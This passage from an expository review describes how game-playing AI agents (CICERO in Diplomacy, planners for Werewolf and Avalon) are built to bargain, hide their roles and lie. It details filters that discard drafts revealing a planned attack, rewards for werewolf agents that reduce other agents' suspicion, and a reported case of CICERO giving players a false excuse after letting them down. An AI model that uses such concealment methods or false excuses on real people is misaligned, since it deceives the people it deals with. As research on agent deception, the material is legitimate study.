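The intent doesn't guarantee a sensible message, so CICERO checks every draft. Sixteen classifiers that look for nonsense do most of the filtering, and any one of them can reject a draft. To train them, Brown and colleagues damaged human messages by swapping place names, deleting earlier parts of the conversation, or having a weaker model fill in missing words. Some classifiers look specifically for wrong numbers, misplaced negatives or bad explanations.

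Together they caught 83% of the nonsense in a test set of 362 messages. But the final settings also rejected 63% of the messages that the team had used for tuning. People had marked only 24% of those messages as nonsense, so more than half of the sensible ones were rejected. This was workable because CICERO could keep drafting until a message passed, which took 2.7 attempts on average at that rate.

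The greater risk was dull messages, since a strict filter favors bland replies over detailed proposals. The dialogue model also tends to copy the style of its earlier messages, so one dull message leads to another. The team chose classifiers that had little effect on message length, and the median message became only 7.3% shorter. They also added a rule against sending two messages of under 20 characters in a row to the same player.

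A separate filter checks each draft against the intent. It estimates how probable CICERO's planned orders look before and after the draft, and rejects the draft if they become noticeably less probable. Of the 20 known mismatches among the 1,013 early messages, it caught 13 (65%). It also rejected 24% of the other messages, or about 18 harmless messages for every contradiction it caught. The team set the threshold using the same messages, so the filter may do worse on new ones. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed its rejections in five further games found that most were "generic waffle" rather than clear contradictions, and thought the conversation was better without them.

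Some errors passed every check. In a test game, CICERO, as Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the move. When Italy pointed out that CICERO had suggested it, CICERO replied that all was well.

### When the plan is an attack

When CICERO writes to a neighbour it is about to attack, the speaker's instruction includes the attack, so an honest message can reveal it. Bakhtin and colleagues accepted this risk because basing messages on the real plan also helped CICERO coordinate with allies. The supplement compares such a leak to announcing "rock" before a round of rock-paper-scissors. The speaker was also more likely to write badly when given a hostile plan, because its training data contained so few honest messages about such plans.

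The intent filter offers no protection here because, by design, it favors drafts that make the planned attack look more probable. It therefore passes a draft that announces the attack and tends to reject one that reassures the victim.

The team therefore added a filter that estimates what each draft would cost. It works as follows:

1. The speaker drafts eight messages.
2. For each one, the planner adds the draft to the conversation and predicts again what the recipient will do.
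3. It then calculates CICERO's expected score if CICERO plays its planned orders against that response. If a draft gives away an attack, the victim will probably defend, and the score falls.
4. If the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, the filter discards the three worst. CICERO picks at random from the rest.

The designers set these thresholds so that the filter would intervene about 15% of the time, to stop the worst blunders without restricting the conversation too much. For the same reason, CICERO doesn't simply send the top-scoring draft.

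The filter compares drafts only with one another, not with the option of sending no message. If all eight drafts reveal the attack about equally, their scores will be close together and the filter won't discard any. If five reveal it and the filter discards three of those, CICERO chooses from the remaining five drafts, two of which still reveal the attack. The calculation also covers only the recipient's response in the current turn, so it would leave out the harm from telling someone who might pass the news to the victim.

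Diplomacy experts compared accepted and rejected drafts in 127 situations. When they had a preference, they chose the accepted draft 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The filter evidently improves messages, but only modestly. The experts were judging which message was better overall, so the figure doesn't measure how many leaks the filter prevented.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop CICERO, remembers a stronger effect in an account published in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). He recalls that when CICERO planned to attack someone, the speaker produced a set of honest drafts, the value filter rejected them all, and CICERO stopped writing to that player. This doesn't fit the supplement, in which five of the eight drafts survive. Other filters may have removed the remaining five, but neither account shows whether they did.

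Zijlstra also reports that after letting a player down, CICERO often opened the next turn by apologizing for not having seen the player's message in time and saying it would otherwise have changed its orders. It did this especially when it was still trying to work with that player. The excuse was false, and Zijlstra suspects that the speaker had picked it up from people, who often say this after a silence. An intent covers present and future moves but not the reasons for past ones, so the intent filter could not check the excuse. Players often accepted it, as long as CICERO didn't use it on them repeatedly.

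*Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a method that uses CICERO's expected-score network to estimate whether another player's proposal is a trap.

### Forty games in a league

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that a program was playing. It averaged 25.8% of the score, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won a tournament with 21 participants.

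No message during the games suggested that anyone had recognized CICERO as a program, although one player said afterwards that they suspected one of its accounts. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that people in a hurry overlooked CICERO's mistakes or took them for human ones.

Conversation also helped CICERO coordinate with other players. The team counted how often one player supported another's move and the other player made that move, which usually requires some coordination. This happened 2.1 times per game with the orders CICERO would have given before any conversation, 2.6 times with its final orders, and 3.5 times for human players.

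The league result can't show whether CICERO owed its success to its moves or its messages, and simulations don't give a clear answer either. Against six agents that only imitated people, CICERO scored 32.0% with messages and 13.7% without them. A version with no intents and no filters did slightly better, at 35.5%, and sending about four times as many messages raised CICERO's score to 50.4%. Brown and colleagues explain that imitation agents associate many friendly messages with friendly behavior, whatever the messages contain. Against six copies of CICERO, removing the intents made no detectable difference. The evidence that intents help therefore comes from the experts' ratings of messages, not from game results.

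### Winning without much persuasion

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate CICERO's tactics from its conversation. They first ran 180 games in which CICERO played all seven powers. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three wrote normally in 60 games. In another 60, only their messages about moves got through, and in the last 60, the researchers replaced their messages with random ones from old games.

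These restrictions made no significant difference to how many supply centres the copies held at the end. Copies that sent only messages about moves did best, but they held just 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages, and the margin of error included zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres.

CICERO can clearly hold its own against copies of itself without meaningful messages, but it is much less clear that it could do so against people. Copies of CICERO are unusually hard to sway with messages, since Brown and colleagues had already found that talking more to them had a negligible effect. Wongkamjan and colleagues left games between people and a restricted CICERO for future work.

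Their 24 games with people used the full version of CICERO, which won 20 of them. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of CICERO filled the other seats, 99 out of 168 in all. If every seat had an equal chance, CICERO would have won about 14 games. It also held more supply centres on average than people did with each of the seven powers. The gap was large for Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

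To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their planned orders before each round of talks. An attempt succeeded if the recipient made a suggested move that was not in the original plan. People and CICERO made such attempts in about 8% of their messages, with different results:

| Sender and recipient | Successful attempts at persuasion | Messages that broke a commitment |
|---|---|---|
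| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to CICERO | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| CICERO to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 7.0% | 0.6% |

CICERO's messages to human players were about half as persuasive as messages from people. Its wording may not fully explain this, because these players, unlike those in the league, had been warned that some of their opponents were programs, and they often worked out which.

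The figures suggest that CICERO broke commitments somewhat less often than people did, but they are rough. The researchers used a program to extract promised moves from messages and compare them with the final orders, and only about half of the cases it flagged were real. The program also couldn't detect a betrayed alliance if nobody had promised a specific move.

Players knew they might be dealing with a machine, and they had little trust in CICERO despite its policy of honesty. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people. They were poor judges, correctly spotting only five lies among the 2,276 messages that people sent one another. They also lied to CICERO more often. By their own account, they told it 273 lies and told other people 45, although they sent it only a little over twice as many messages.

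The same group later tested CICERO as an adviser in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024). In twelve games, 41 players received suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither, assigned at random each turn. Players gained the most supply centres when they saw both. Suggested moves alone were associated with a slight gain, and suggested messages alone with a loss. Beginners accepted 32.6% of the moves but only 6.3% of the messages, while experienced players accepted 6.4% of the moves and 3.4% of the messages.

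Acceptance rates probably understate the influence of the suggested messages, since players often sent a reworded version. When CICERO suggested "bounce in Galicia again?", meaning that both sides should move there and block each other, one player wrote "Do you want to bounce in Galicia again?" Other suggestions did not fit the player's aims. After Italy took Warsaw from Russia, CICERO proposed a deflecting reply to Russia's complaint. The player ignored the suggestion, asked Turkey for support and kept the city.

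## Werewolf, 2024: a planner that writes an outline of the speech

A list of planned moves covers most of what two players have to settle in Diplomacy, but very little of what they have to settle in Werewolf, where the only regular public action is voting and most of the talk before a vote is about who has which role. Player 3, for example, is the werewolf who has to answer the real Seer's accusation against a teammate. An instruction in CICERO's style could include Player 3's planned vote for Player 8, but not the two lies the speech depends on, which are claiming to be the Seer and vouching for Player 9.

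Wu and colleagues split people's speeches in recorded games into single statements and counted what each was about. About 60% concerned someone's role or faction, 27% concerned whether a particular player was a werewolf, and only 9% concerned votes.

Moves are also a poor summary of what other players have said. Bakhtin and colleagues had CICERO interpret a message by predicting the moves that would follow it. Wu and colleagues tried this in Werewolf by fine-tuning a model to predict players' next actions from the game and discussion so far. In 100 test games, the model was right 37.0% of the time on the first day, 30.3% on the second and 36.6% after that. It was somewhat more accurate on votes, at 43% to 45%. Early speakers often name several suspects and choose between them only after hearing everyone else.

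Some of these actions were close to unpredictable. The werewolves choose their first victim before anyone has spoken, and the model predicted that choice correctly 13.3% of the time, barely better than picking one of nine players at random. A larger model might have predicted votes better, but even a perfect prediction of the votes would leave out who had claimed to be the Seer, which the next speaker needs to know.

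*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had raised the related objection that CICERO's planner chooses from a fixed, finite set of moves, whereas free conversation has no such set.

### A table of players and claims

Wu and colleagues found that GPT models were good at extracting what a speech said and at writing a convincing one from a basic instruction, such as to pretend to be the Seer and accuse Player 3. The models were weak at the steps in between, so the planner handled those. Without it, the models too readily treated other players' claims as true, and they lacked knowledge of common tactics, such as accusing a fellow werewolf to gain the villagers' trust.

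The planner and the language models communicate through a table with a row for each player and a column for each attribute, such as a role, a Seer's check or a vote. Each cell is empty or holds one value from a short list. The categories include the roles, "gold water" (a player whom the Seer has checked and found good) and "silver water" (a player whom the Witch has saved). A claim can also include a degree of certainty, such as "is", "might be" or "is not".

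Suppose Player 3 says that he is the Seer, that he checked Player 9 and found him good, and that he suspects Player 8. In simplified form, with the six empty rows left out, the table looks like this:

| Player | Role or faction | Seer's check | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (speaking) | is the Seer | checked Player 9 | – |
| 8 | might be a werewolf | – | – |
| 9 | is good (gold water) | – | – |

This table is an instruction if Player 3's planner produces it before the speech, and a record of what Player 3 said if another agent's listener fills it in afterwards. The language models read and write this information as JSON, a standard text format for structured data.

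CICERO's intents contained its real plans, but the Werewolf planner can put a lie in its outline as easily as a true statement. Player 3 knows that Players 6 and 7 are his fellow werewolves, and he can leave that out.

The format also turns choosing what to say into many small classification problems. When the planner votes, it assigns a probability to each player it could vote for and picks one. It fills in a cell the same way, by assigning a probability to each permitted value. With *N* players and *M* attributes, a speech becomes *N* × *M* such choices, which the planner can learn with the same algorithm it uses for votes and night actions. Its network takes in up to ten past records for each player, along with the votes, deaths and other facts of the game, and outputs an action or a filled-in table, so it never processes sentences.

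Small, separate choices can conflict. According to the speaker's prompt, an instruction may give one player two incompatible roles, such as Witch and Hunter. The speaker is then supposed to pick one at random, which leaves part of the strategy to chance.

### Learning from people

The training data came from about 18,800 games on Fanlang, a Chinese platform where people play Werewolf by voice. Wu and colleagues recorded about 6,000 hours of speech and transcribed it with a speech recognizer that got 3.7% of characters wrong. They then had GPT-3.5 convert 260,000 speeches into tables.

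This gave them a record of human choices in the format the planner uses. For each point in a game, they had the situation, the action the person took and a table of what the person said. The tables probably contain a fair number of mistakes. Even the worked examples in the listener's prompt have some. In one, Player 3 reports checking Player 6 and asks for a vote against him, but the sample answer lists Players 1, 6 and 8 as werewolves.

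The planner learned from these records and from self-play, by minimizing a combined loss:

L = α × L_BC + L_RL + β × L_id

- **L_BC** is the imitation loss, the average of −log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the planner gives to the human choice *a* in situation *s*. A choice that the planner considered 50% likely adds 0.69, and one that it considered 5% likely adds 3.0.
- **L_RL** is the reinforcement loss, the average of −(π(a|s)/π′(a|s)) × A. Here π′ is the planner before the update, and A, the *advantage*, is how much better the choice turned out than the planner expected. Minimizing this loss makes choices with a positive advantage more likely. The algorithm, PPO, limits how far a single update can move the probabilities.
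- **L_id** trains the planner to predict every player's real role, separately from what it says about them.

The weight β was 0.1, and α fell from 0.1 to 0.01 during training. For each game, the program randomly selected either a replay of a human game, for imitation learning, or a self-play game, for reinforcement learning.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate model for each faction because they found it much harder to train werewolves to speak. Villagers can mostly say what they think, but werewolves have to imitate a villager's reasoning even though they already know who the werewolves are. To keep the two sides evenly matched, the werewolf model received five training iterations for every one given to the good faction's model.

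To stop the planners from settling on a single style of play, they also trained four in parallel and included saved versions in the games. In an average game, the newest models controlled three players, and versions drawn at random from the last 500 saved controlled the other six.

### Rewards for speech and suspicion

Good players get +2 for a win and −2 for a loss, half the stakes for werewolves. Because winning and losing provide little guidance about individual speeches, Wu and colleagues added many rewards for specific actions. A good player gets +2 for correctly naming a werewolf in a speech and −2 for naming the wrong player. The Seer gets +2 each for announcing the role and correctly reporting the previous night's check. Any player gets +1 for announcing a vote and then casting it, and +0.5 for claiming to belong to the good faction. The rewards therefore already include much of the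 conventional strategy, so the planner doesn't have to discover it.

Werewolves also get a reward for lowering suspicion, based on the good players' predictions of everyone's role. The program adds up the probabilities that these players give to a particular werewolf being the Seer and rewards the werewolf with four times any increase in this sum. The multiplier is two for the Witch and one for the Hunter or a villager.

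Suppose Player 3's speech leads each of the six good players to move 10 percentage points of probability from "werewolf" to "Seer". The sum rises by 0.6, and Player 3 earns 2.4, more than half the reward for winning the game. If the same probability moved to "villager", he would earn 0.6. But the good players in this calculation are other copies of the program, so the werewolf learns what fools those copies, and people later proved harder to fool.

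Despite the higher reward, the werewolves stopped claiming to be the Seer altogether when α fell to zero, because posing as an ordinary villager was easier. Wu and colleagues explain that a false Seer claim is hard to make convincing and hard to learn by reinforcement. They kept α at 0.01 so that human examples would preserve the tactic.

The werewolves probably stopped claiming to be the Seer because their early attempts failed, before they got good at it. The paper doesn't report how often the planner won without imitation, so they might conceivably have been right to stop. But that seems unlikely, because if no werewolf ever claims to be the Seer, the good players have every reason to believe anyone who does, and a false claim should then become more effective. CICERO's planner similarly had to be kept close to human play.

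### Practising without a speaker

In the planner's self-play games, each instruction goes directly into the other players' records without being turned into speech, as though the speaker had worded it perfectly and every listener had understood it. Wu and colleagues chose this shortcut because language models generate text far more slowly than the planner makes decisions. The shortcut let them simulate games on 700 processors without calling a language model.

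The shortcut keeps the reward from reaching the speaker, so the reward can't distort the speaker's language as it did in the bargaining agents of 2017. But the planner never learns to allow for the speaker's mistakes. In practice games, an instruction with five accusations is delivered as reliably as one with two, while a real speaker has more chances to mix up a player number in the longer one. The planner therefore has no reason to prefer instructions that are easy to word, or that would do little harm if the speaker got them slightly wrong.

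The planner also can't learn how much depends on the wording, because two players who both claim to be the Seer produce nearly identical entries in the table, even if one argues well and the other badly. This may be another reason why reinforcement learning made so little use of the false Seer claim, which a werewolf has to defend against the real Seer. The replayed human games contain the listener's mistakes, but the planner only learns to copy what people did in them and gets no examples of its own instructions going wrong.

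### Two kinds of speaker

Wu and colleagues tried two ways of turning the table into speech. In one, they gave GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 the rules of the game, the current situation, all earlier speeches and the instruction. They told the model to include everything in the instruction, invent no facts and insist that it belonged to the good faction. They also banned stock phrases such as "stay alert" and "defend the village", which would have made the speeches sound less like a human player's.

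For the other speaker, they fine-tuned ChatGLM-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They already had 260,000 pairs of speeches and tables for training a listener of the same size to turn speeches into tables. They reversed the pairs to train the speaker, which received the table, the game state and the earlier speeches, and learned to produce the speech that the person had actually given. For example, if a player had said that he was the Witch and had poisoned Player 5, the speaker learned to produce those words from a table containing these two claims.

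Labelling was much simpler than for CICERO, because a Werewolf label records only what the player said, not what they intended to do. When a werewolf falsely claims to be the Seer, the claim is labelled "Seer", and the planner later uses the same label to make the speaker tell that lie. The speaker could therefore learn from many human lies, unlike CICERO's speaker.

The reversal also has a drawback, because the table leaves out some of what people said and rarely records the reasons behind an accusation. The original speeches contain all of this, so a model that learns to reproduce them from the tables also learns to add things the instruction doesn't mention. These additions make its speeches fuller and more natural, but the planner doesn't control them.

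Wu and colleagues had their ten experienced players rank about 2,000 speeches written for some 400 moments in real games. The judges preferred speeches written from the planner's instructions to those the same GPT model wrote without them. They also ranked the fine-tuned speaker, guided by the planner, above unguided GPT-4, a far more capable general model. The instructions made the most difference for werewolves, mainly because unguided werewolves often gave themselves away. They made little difference for villagers, who have no private information to report. GPT-3.5 also gained little from them as the Seer, whose job is mostly to announce the previous night's result.

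### Win rates with and without the planner

Wu and colleagues then ran three sets of about 600 games, and each set had a different mix of agents in the nine seats. The agents without a planner summarized each speech and then chose their own actions and words. The table shows how often each agent's side won, across all roles.

| Agent | GPT-3.5 mix | GPT-4 mix | Combined mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 36.7% | – | 33.0% |
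| GPT-3.5 with planner | 47.4% | – | 45.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | – | 37.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4 with planner | – | 41.1% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned speaker with planner | 50.3% | 43.1% | 45.9% |

The planner added 11 to 12 percentage points for GPT-3.5 but only 3 to 4 for GPT-4. Wu and colleagues give no margins of error. With this number of games, chance could account for much of GPT-4's gain in either mix, although the gain appeared in both. The fine-tuned speaker did about as well as GPT-4 when both had the planner. When the planner chose the content, the speaker's size seems to have mattered little for winning.

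The average win rates are below 50% because the werewolves, who fill only three of the nine seats, won most of the games. They won about 78% of games in the GPT-4 mix, compared with 50.7% of the human games on Fanlang. Wu and colleagues attribute the higher rate largely to GPT-4 without the planner, which was too cautious about voting and using its powers when it played for the good faction.

These results also don't show how much the outline of the speech contributed, because the planner chose the votes and night actions too. Wu and colleagues scored those decisions separately, with points for voting against werewolves or poisoning them and penalties for targeting good players. GPT-4 improved mainly as the Witch and the Hunter, whose scores depend heavily on whom they poison or shoot. So at least part of its higher win rate may have come from better targets rather than better speeches. They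 didn't test an agent that used the planner only for actions or only for speech, which would have separated the two effects.

### Three designs compared

Another experiment compared the full outline with two other ways of connecting a planner to a language model. All three agents used GPT-4 for listening and speaking.

| What the planner does | Overall | Good faction | Werewolves |
|---|---|---|---|
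| Chooses a move only | 34.4% | 28.5% | 47.9% |
| Chooses among the model's proposals | 47.8% | 37.4% | 67.7% |
| Writes the full outline | 53.5% | 41.6% | 75.2% |

For the moves-only agent, Wu and colleagues reduced the table to a single entry, the speaker's future action. They call it a variant of CICERO, but it has neither CICERO's search algorithm nor its specially trained dialogue model, so its 34.4% isn't evidence of how the real CICERO would have done. It does show how much the agent loses when its planner and language model can exchange only a move. The planner could no longer specify a false role claim, and it no longer received other players' role claims. The experiment can't separate the harm caused by each of these restrictions.

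The design that chooses among proposals comes from Xu and colleagues, who wanted to correct the language model's biases without restricting what it could say. They found that GPT-4 could explain a strategy and then fail to follow it. In 100 games of rock-paper-scissors, it concluded every time that it should choose at random, but it still chose rock too often. In their seven-player version of Werewolf, the language model therefore drafts several speeches, with a prompt to make each strategically different from the earlier ones, and a small network trained by reinforcement learning picks one. No one has to design a table of permitted claims, but the planner can't choose a strategy that the language model didn't propose.

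For their comparison, Wu and colleagues changed this design so that GPT-4 proposed three outlines instead of three finished speeches, and the planner picked one for GPT-4 to expand. Generating proposals was slow, so they trained this planner on only 1,000 recorded games, without self-play. In training, it learned to choose the outline of what a person had said over two outlines proposed by GPT-4. During a game, GPT-4 proposed all three outlines, so the planner never had a human one to choose.

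The gap between 47.8% and 53.5% therefore reflects differences in both training and design. It is consistent with the idea that a planner does better when it can write its own outline, but Xu and colleagues' original method, which includes its own reinforcement learning against a varied population of agents, might have narrowed the gap. The moves-only agent is so far behind that its result is harder to discount.

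### A format for one game

The table works because Wu and colleagues fitted it closely to Werewolf. They acknowledge that the format may not transfer directly to other tasks, and that the agent's performance depends on how much the table can express. They suggest replacing the table with hidden vectors, which are lists of numbers that a network learns from data. These would transfer to new tasks more easily, but people couldn't read them and would have less control over the speech.

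A planner of this kind has to be trained on the roles it will meet. In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the design for a version of Werewolf with a Guard, who can protect one player each night. When they replaced the Guard with a Hunter, the planner stopped working properly, and they left the agent out of the tournament for that version. Wu and colleagues had trained their own planner with a Hunter, so the role itself was not the problem.

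Ye and colleagues argue against separating planning from wording because they think language, intention and action belong together. They instead trained a single language model, MaKTO, first on annotated games by expert players and then on its own good and bad decisions in games against other models. In the version with the Guard, MaKTO won 61.0% of its games on average, compared with 55.0% for the rebuilt planner agent and 49.6% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Directly against the planner agent, MaKTO won 53 games out of 100, which could easily be chance. The planner agent played well for the villagers but badly as a werewolf, where they found it too aggressive and prone to contradict itself.

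The agents differed more in how human they seemed. In games that mixed people and programs, the human players judged whether each other player was a person. They were right about the planner agent 76.1% of the time, about as often as for GPT-4o (76.6%), but only 48.9% of the time for MaKTO. The instructions evidently didn't make the planner agent pass for a person, but its speech may not be the only reason, since players could also judge by how an agent voted.

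MaKTO keeps the outline. Before each speech, it writes down the role it will present, a label for each of the other players and the vote it will call for. The same model then writes the speech. Because the outline is ordinary text, adding a role takes only a new word, and MaKTO could play the version with the Hunter without further training. It had the highest average there too, at 56.3%, just ahead of GPT-4o at 56.0%.

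*Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) still gives the planner a limited set of options, but the program finds them by grouping free-form statements into strategies, much as Yarats and Lewis had a network learn its own codes for bargaining messages. An algorithm for games with hidden information then works out how often to use each strategy, and further training teaches the language model to follow the result. The program repeats these steps, adding new strategies as it goes.

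## Self-incrimination in the Werewolf experiments

Win rates are a poor measure of how well an agent hides its role. In the games among GPT-3.5 agents, GPT-3.5 without the planner won 53.4% of the time as a werewolf, slightly more often than the human werewolves on Fanlang. But in a separate test, experienced players judged three-quarters of its werewolf speeches unacceptable, mainly because it had revealed its role. If it revealed its role as often during the games, the other agents made little use of that information.

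In that test, ten experienced players ranked speeches by five systems for about 400 moments in real games. Wu and colleagues showed them the speeches in random order, without naming the systems, and had them mark the unacceptable ones before ranking the rest. The researchers switched the filter off to see what each speaker produced on a single attempt. The table shows the share of speeches that the players accepted.

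| System | Seer | Witch | Hunter | Villager | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.8% | 93.8% | 24.8% |
| GPT-3.5 with planner | 96.9% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4 alone | 100% | 90.6% | 97% | 96.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4 with planner | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.2% |
| Fine-tuned speaker with planner | 90.6% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 96.2% |

Raters counted other errors besides saying "I am a Werewolf." A speech also failed if a self-declared Seer claimed to have poisoned someone, if the speaker called a player good and then proposed exiling him, or if the speaker urged a vote against himself or a player who had already left the game. Raters did not count wrong guesses about other players' roles as errors.

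The werewolf column therefore doesn't show exactly how many speakers hid their role. Wu and colleagues attribute the low figures mainly to exposed identities, and the villager column supports this explanation. Villagers can break nearly all the same rules, but GPT-3.5 on its own broke them in only 6.2% of its villager speeches, compared with 75.2% of its werewolf speeches. Lying may account for some of the gap, since a werewolf who invents a role has more chances to contradict the rules. The column may also miss some self-incrimination, because a speech that made its author look guilty without an obvious error would have passed.

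### Following the plan

The planner raised GPT-4's share of acceptable werewolf speeches from 66.7% to 96.2%, but it barely helped GPT-3.5. The percentages fit a sample of 105 werewolf speeches per system. If that was the sample size, GPT-4 went from 70 acceptable speeches to 101, while GPT-3.5 went from 26 to 30, which could easily be chance.

With the planner's instructions, all of GPT-3.5's Witch and Hunter speeches were acceptable. A Witch's instructions usually match her real role, but a werewolf's speaker has to keep up the false claim in its plan while its prompt gives a different role. The prompt also told the speaker to firmly believe that it belonged to the good faction, but GPT-3.5 often failed to follow this advice.

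The game log in which GPT-4 confessed on Player 9's behalf also includes the other systems' speeches for the same turn. GPT-3.5 alone introduced Player 9 as a civilian, then said that the only werewolves left were "me and Player 8". GPT-4 alone began, "As Werewolf Player 9, I'm going to firmly consider myself a good guy." This wording closely follows the prompt, so the model seems to have included its instructions in the speech.

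GPT-3.5 with the planner hid Player 9's role only because it ignored the faulty instruction that had led GPT-4 to confess. It presented Player 9 as a villager instead. A model that follows the planner more closely is safer only if the planner's instructions are sound.

The fine-tuned speaker matched GPT-4 at 96.2%, although it had only 6 billion parameters. Training on one game can evidently make up for a lack of general ability. But the model learned from human speeches, and human werewolves have good reason not to confess, so it may have learned to hide its role whatever the instruction was, rather than to follow instructions well. Wu and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by testing the model without the planner, but they didn't.

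All of these results describe models from 2023. The GPT-3.5 version dates from June of that year and the GPT-4 version from November.

### What the filter lets through

In full games, the filter can stop some of these errors before anyone hears them. It compares the listener's table of the draft's claims with the instruction, under three rules:

- Claims about the speaker must match the instruction exactly.
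- Claims about other players must be consistent with whatever the instruction contains about them.
- On matters that the instruction leaves out, the speaker has some leeway.

If no draft passes, rules produce a fallback speech from the player's role, the abilities he has used and the planner's guesses about the other players.

Suppose again that Player 3, a werewolf, has to claim to be the Seer, vouch for Player 9 and accuse Player 8. These are the results the rules should give for four possible remarks in his draft:

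| Remark in the draft | Result |
|---|---|
| "I'm just a villager." | Rejected, because the instruction has him as the Seer |
| "I trust Player 8." | Rejected, because it contradicts the accusation |
| "Player 6 is definitely good." | Passes, because the instruction leaves Player 6 out |
| "Player 5, whom we killed last night, was good." | May pass, because the instruction leaves Player 5 out |

The third remark is risky because Player 6 is a fellow werewolf. If the villagers later identify Player 6, they will remember who vouched for him. The fourth is close to a confession, but only the word "we" incriminates the speaker. The listener could record Player 5 as good and as the werewolves' victim, and miss what the sentence reveals about the speaker. GPT-3.5 made this kind of slip in the game log when it mentioned a good player "who was knifed by us".

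Other leaks go undetected because the table has no place for them. In the log, GPT-4 working alone said it suspected Player 8 and itself of being on the same side. Wu and colleagues' list of categories for the planner's records covers roles, votes and uses of abilities, but not alliances. The listener also summarizes each speech before filling in the table, so a brief slip could be lost in the summary.

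The filter needs an instruction to compare the draft with, so it couldn't have protected GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 when they were used without the planner, which is when GPT-4 needed protection most.

### Errors over a whole game

A low error rate per speech can still mean frequent trouble over a game. If a speech is acceptable with probability *a*, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad speech among *n* is

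1 − aⁿ

Suppose that each of the three werewolves makes one speech a day for three days, nine in total. Suppose also that a filter catches 65% of bad drafts and never rejects a good one, and that an acceptable speech always replaces a rejected draft. The share of bad speeches then falls to 35% of its original value.

| Werewolves' speaker | Bad speeches before filtering | At least one in nine, no filter | At least one in nine, with filter |
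|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 33.3% | 97% | 67% |
| GPT-4 with planner | 3.8% | 29% | 11% |

For GPT-4 alone, this would have to be a different kind of filter that needs no instruction. The 65% is also an assumption, because it is the share of known contradictions that CICERO's intent filter caught, and Wu and colleagues give no such figure for their own filter.

The assumption of nine speeches is high, since the villagers may exile a werewolf early. With five speeches and no filter, the chances fall to 87% and 18%. Assuming that errors are independent probably also makes the figures too high, because errors are likely to cluster in difficult situations, and two slips in one game spoil only that game. The filter may help less than the table suggests, since the same speaker usually writes the replacement. If each new draft is as likely to be bad as the first, and the speaker can keep trying,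 the filtered figures rise to 77% and 12%.

The 3.8% figure is uncertain. If it came from four bad speeches out of 105, the true rate could plausibly be between 1.5% and 9.4%. The chance that at least one of nine speeches is bad would then be between 13% and 59%.

A confession can expose a teammate as well as the speaker, as "me and Player 8" shows, though not every bad speech is a confession. To keep the chance of at least one bad speech in nine below 5%, a speaker could make only about one bad speech in every 176. None of the speakers tested came near that rate as a werewolf.

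### Asking how others will hear the speech

A draft can match its instruction and still give the speaker away, so another approach is to consider how other players would react to it. *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had agents do this in Avalon, a social deduction game where some good players also have something to hide.

Their version has four good players and two evil ones. A leader proposes a team for a quest, everyone votes on the team, and its members secretly support or sabotage the quest. The good side needs three successful quests out of five. One good player, Merlin, knows who the evil players are. He has to steer his side away from them without revealing his role, because if the good side is about to win, an evil player called the Assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is, and a correct guess wins the game for evil.

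Before speaking, an agent goes through five steps:

1. It guesses the other players' roles from the game so far.
2. It writes private thoughts about the situation and its aims.
3. It drafts a speech.
4. It asks how each role, good and evil, would interpret the draft, and whether anything in it hints at the agent's own role.
5. It revises both the thoughts and the speech.

The agent's private thoughts serve as its plan, and language models produce both the thoughts and the wording, without a separately trained planner. In one example, the baseline agent, which reasoned step by step but lacked the five stages, played Merlin and objected to a team by announcing that he was Merlin and knew it included an evil player. With the five stages, Merlin expressed doubts about the team without explaining how he knew.

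Wang and colleagues suggest that the private thoughts help because models tend to repeat whatever is in their prompt, and repeating it in private does no harm. The agent can then remove anything that still reached the draft when it redrafts. Unlike the Werewolf filter, this step could in principle catch a confession that came from the plan, since the agent considers the effect of the words and not just whether they match the plan. CICERO's value filter also judged drafts by the likely reaction, but estimated that reaction from predicted moves.

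To measure concealment, the researchers collected prompts from 20 complete games and used four versions of the agent to generate a speech for each good player. GPT-4 then compared the speeches in pairs and chose the one less likely to expose information the player should hide. It chose the full method's speeches more often than the baseline's. Having the agent consider how others would hear its speech improved concealment in the full method but not in a version without the private thinking.

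This is weaker evidence than the raters' judgments in Werewolf, because it shows which of two speeches GPT-4 chose, not how often either one gave away hidden information. The comparison covered only two good roles, Merlin and Percival (who knows that one of two people is Merlin), so it didn't test whether evil players hid their guilt. Redrafting affected the evil side's success more than the good side's, which is some indirect evidence on that point.

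Some of the improvement in Avalon may also have come from using a stronger model. In the full method, GPT-3.5 wrote the first drafts and GPT-4 revised them, whereas the baseline used only GPT-3.5. In Werewolf, GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 at hiding a role even without a planner. Wang and colleagues checked for this effect in the good side's win rate, which was 83.3% with the full method and 40.0% with a baseline using only GPT-4. They report no such check for concealment. GPT-4 also judged speeches that it had revised.

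The extra care made the agents' speeches more formal and detailed than people's. When the researchers prompted for more human-like speech, the success rate fell from 83.3% to 77.8%. Making the private thoughts more human-like too lowered it to 70.0%.

### What people noticed

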